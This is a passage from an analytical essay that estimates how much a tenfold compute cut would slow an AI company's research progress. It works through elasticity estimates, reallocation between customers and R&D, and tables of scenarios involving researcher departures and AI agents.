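| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Fall in research output (m) | N at β = 1 | N at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
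| AI researchers' survey answers | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Supercomputer time, direct estimate | 0.61 | 4.1 times | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Lost funding that nobody replaced | 1 | 10 times | 10 | 10 |
| Supercomputer time, headline claim | 1.5 | 32 times | 18 | 15 |

The differences in N are much smaller than the differences in m because training compute falls tenfold in every row. Even a company whose researchers needed no compute to find new algorithms would need chips to train models that use those algorithms.

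The last row is implausible even apart from the faulty arithmetic behind the 1.5. A company that dropped nine-tenths of its projects at random would still keep about 10% of its output, unless the projects depended on one another, so m should be at most about 10.

The other elasticities come from much smaller cuts, and applying them to a tenfold cut magnifies any error in them. In the study of federal cuts, scientists' total funding fell by 14%. On the logarithmic scale the formula uses, a 90% cut is 15 times as large. It is over four times as large as a 41% shortfall, which only about a tenth of the supercomputer grants reached. The uncertainty in the supercomputer estimate alone (0.25 to 0.97) gives values of m from 1.8 to 9.3.

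That range also assumes a constant elasticity. If staff and compute are poor substitutes, the survey answer about gaining compute is consistent with keeping only 14% of research effort after a tenfold cut. In that case, m is 7 and N is between 8.4 and 8.9.

The 14% funding cut was also temporary, and the scientists kept equipment and staff they had already paid for. A tenfold compute cut that lasted for years would leave an AI company with fewer existing resources to use, though it would keep its weights, data and software.

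### Reallocation, departures and agents

A company can soften the cut by taking compute from its customers. Suppose it splits its compute evenly between customers and R&D, and its total then falls tenfold. If it gives all the remaining compute to R&D, R&D loses four-fifths of its compute instead of nine-tenths, and N falls from 5.0 to 3.1 at β = 1. But the company would give up its revenue, which it may need to pay for the remaining chips. If it protected customers instead, R&D compute would fall more than tenfold.

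Moving compute between experiments and training helps less than it seems. According to the formula, the share of R&D compute that should go to training is:

Best share for training = β / (β + e)

The total doesn't appear in this expression, so a company already at the best split would have no reason to change it after a cut. At β = 1 and e = 0.4, the best share is 71%. OpenAI's share was about 10% in 2024, and the formula implies that raising it to 20% would make progress about 38% faster.

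A company would be unlikely to overlook such a gain. Other uses of compute, such as generating data and training unreleased models, may also act as training, in which case the formula may still be about right. Otherwise the formula gives final training runs too much weight, and the true slowdown is closer to m.

Researchers can also choose work that needs less compute. The AI Futures Project says its model leaves this out, and expects it to matter most when AI provides abundant research labor. Some experiments would need less compute even without a change of topic. If a company makes its full-size training runs ten times smaller, an experiment at a fixed fraction of full size also needs a tenth of the compute. In the most favorable case, researchers run as many useful experiments as before and m is 1, but N is still 3.2 at β = 1 and 4.6 at β = 2. The company would also miss methods that work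 only at large scale.

Departures and automation have the opposite effect. The table uses Tadepalli's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, except in the row on duplicated work.

| Situation after a tenfold cut | m | N at β = 1 | N at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers stay, no AI agents | 2.8 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Half the researchers leave, no AI agents | 4.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Agents did half the research labor | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
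| Agents did all of it, and duplicated much of each other's work | 5.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Agents did all of it, without duplication | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The row on duplicated work uses assumed elasticities of 0.5 for experiment compute and 0.25 for the number of agents, so a company that loses 90% of its agents loses much less than 90% of their useful work. The remaining agents also work at largely the same quality and speed, unless the company has to switch to smaller models.
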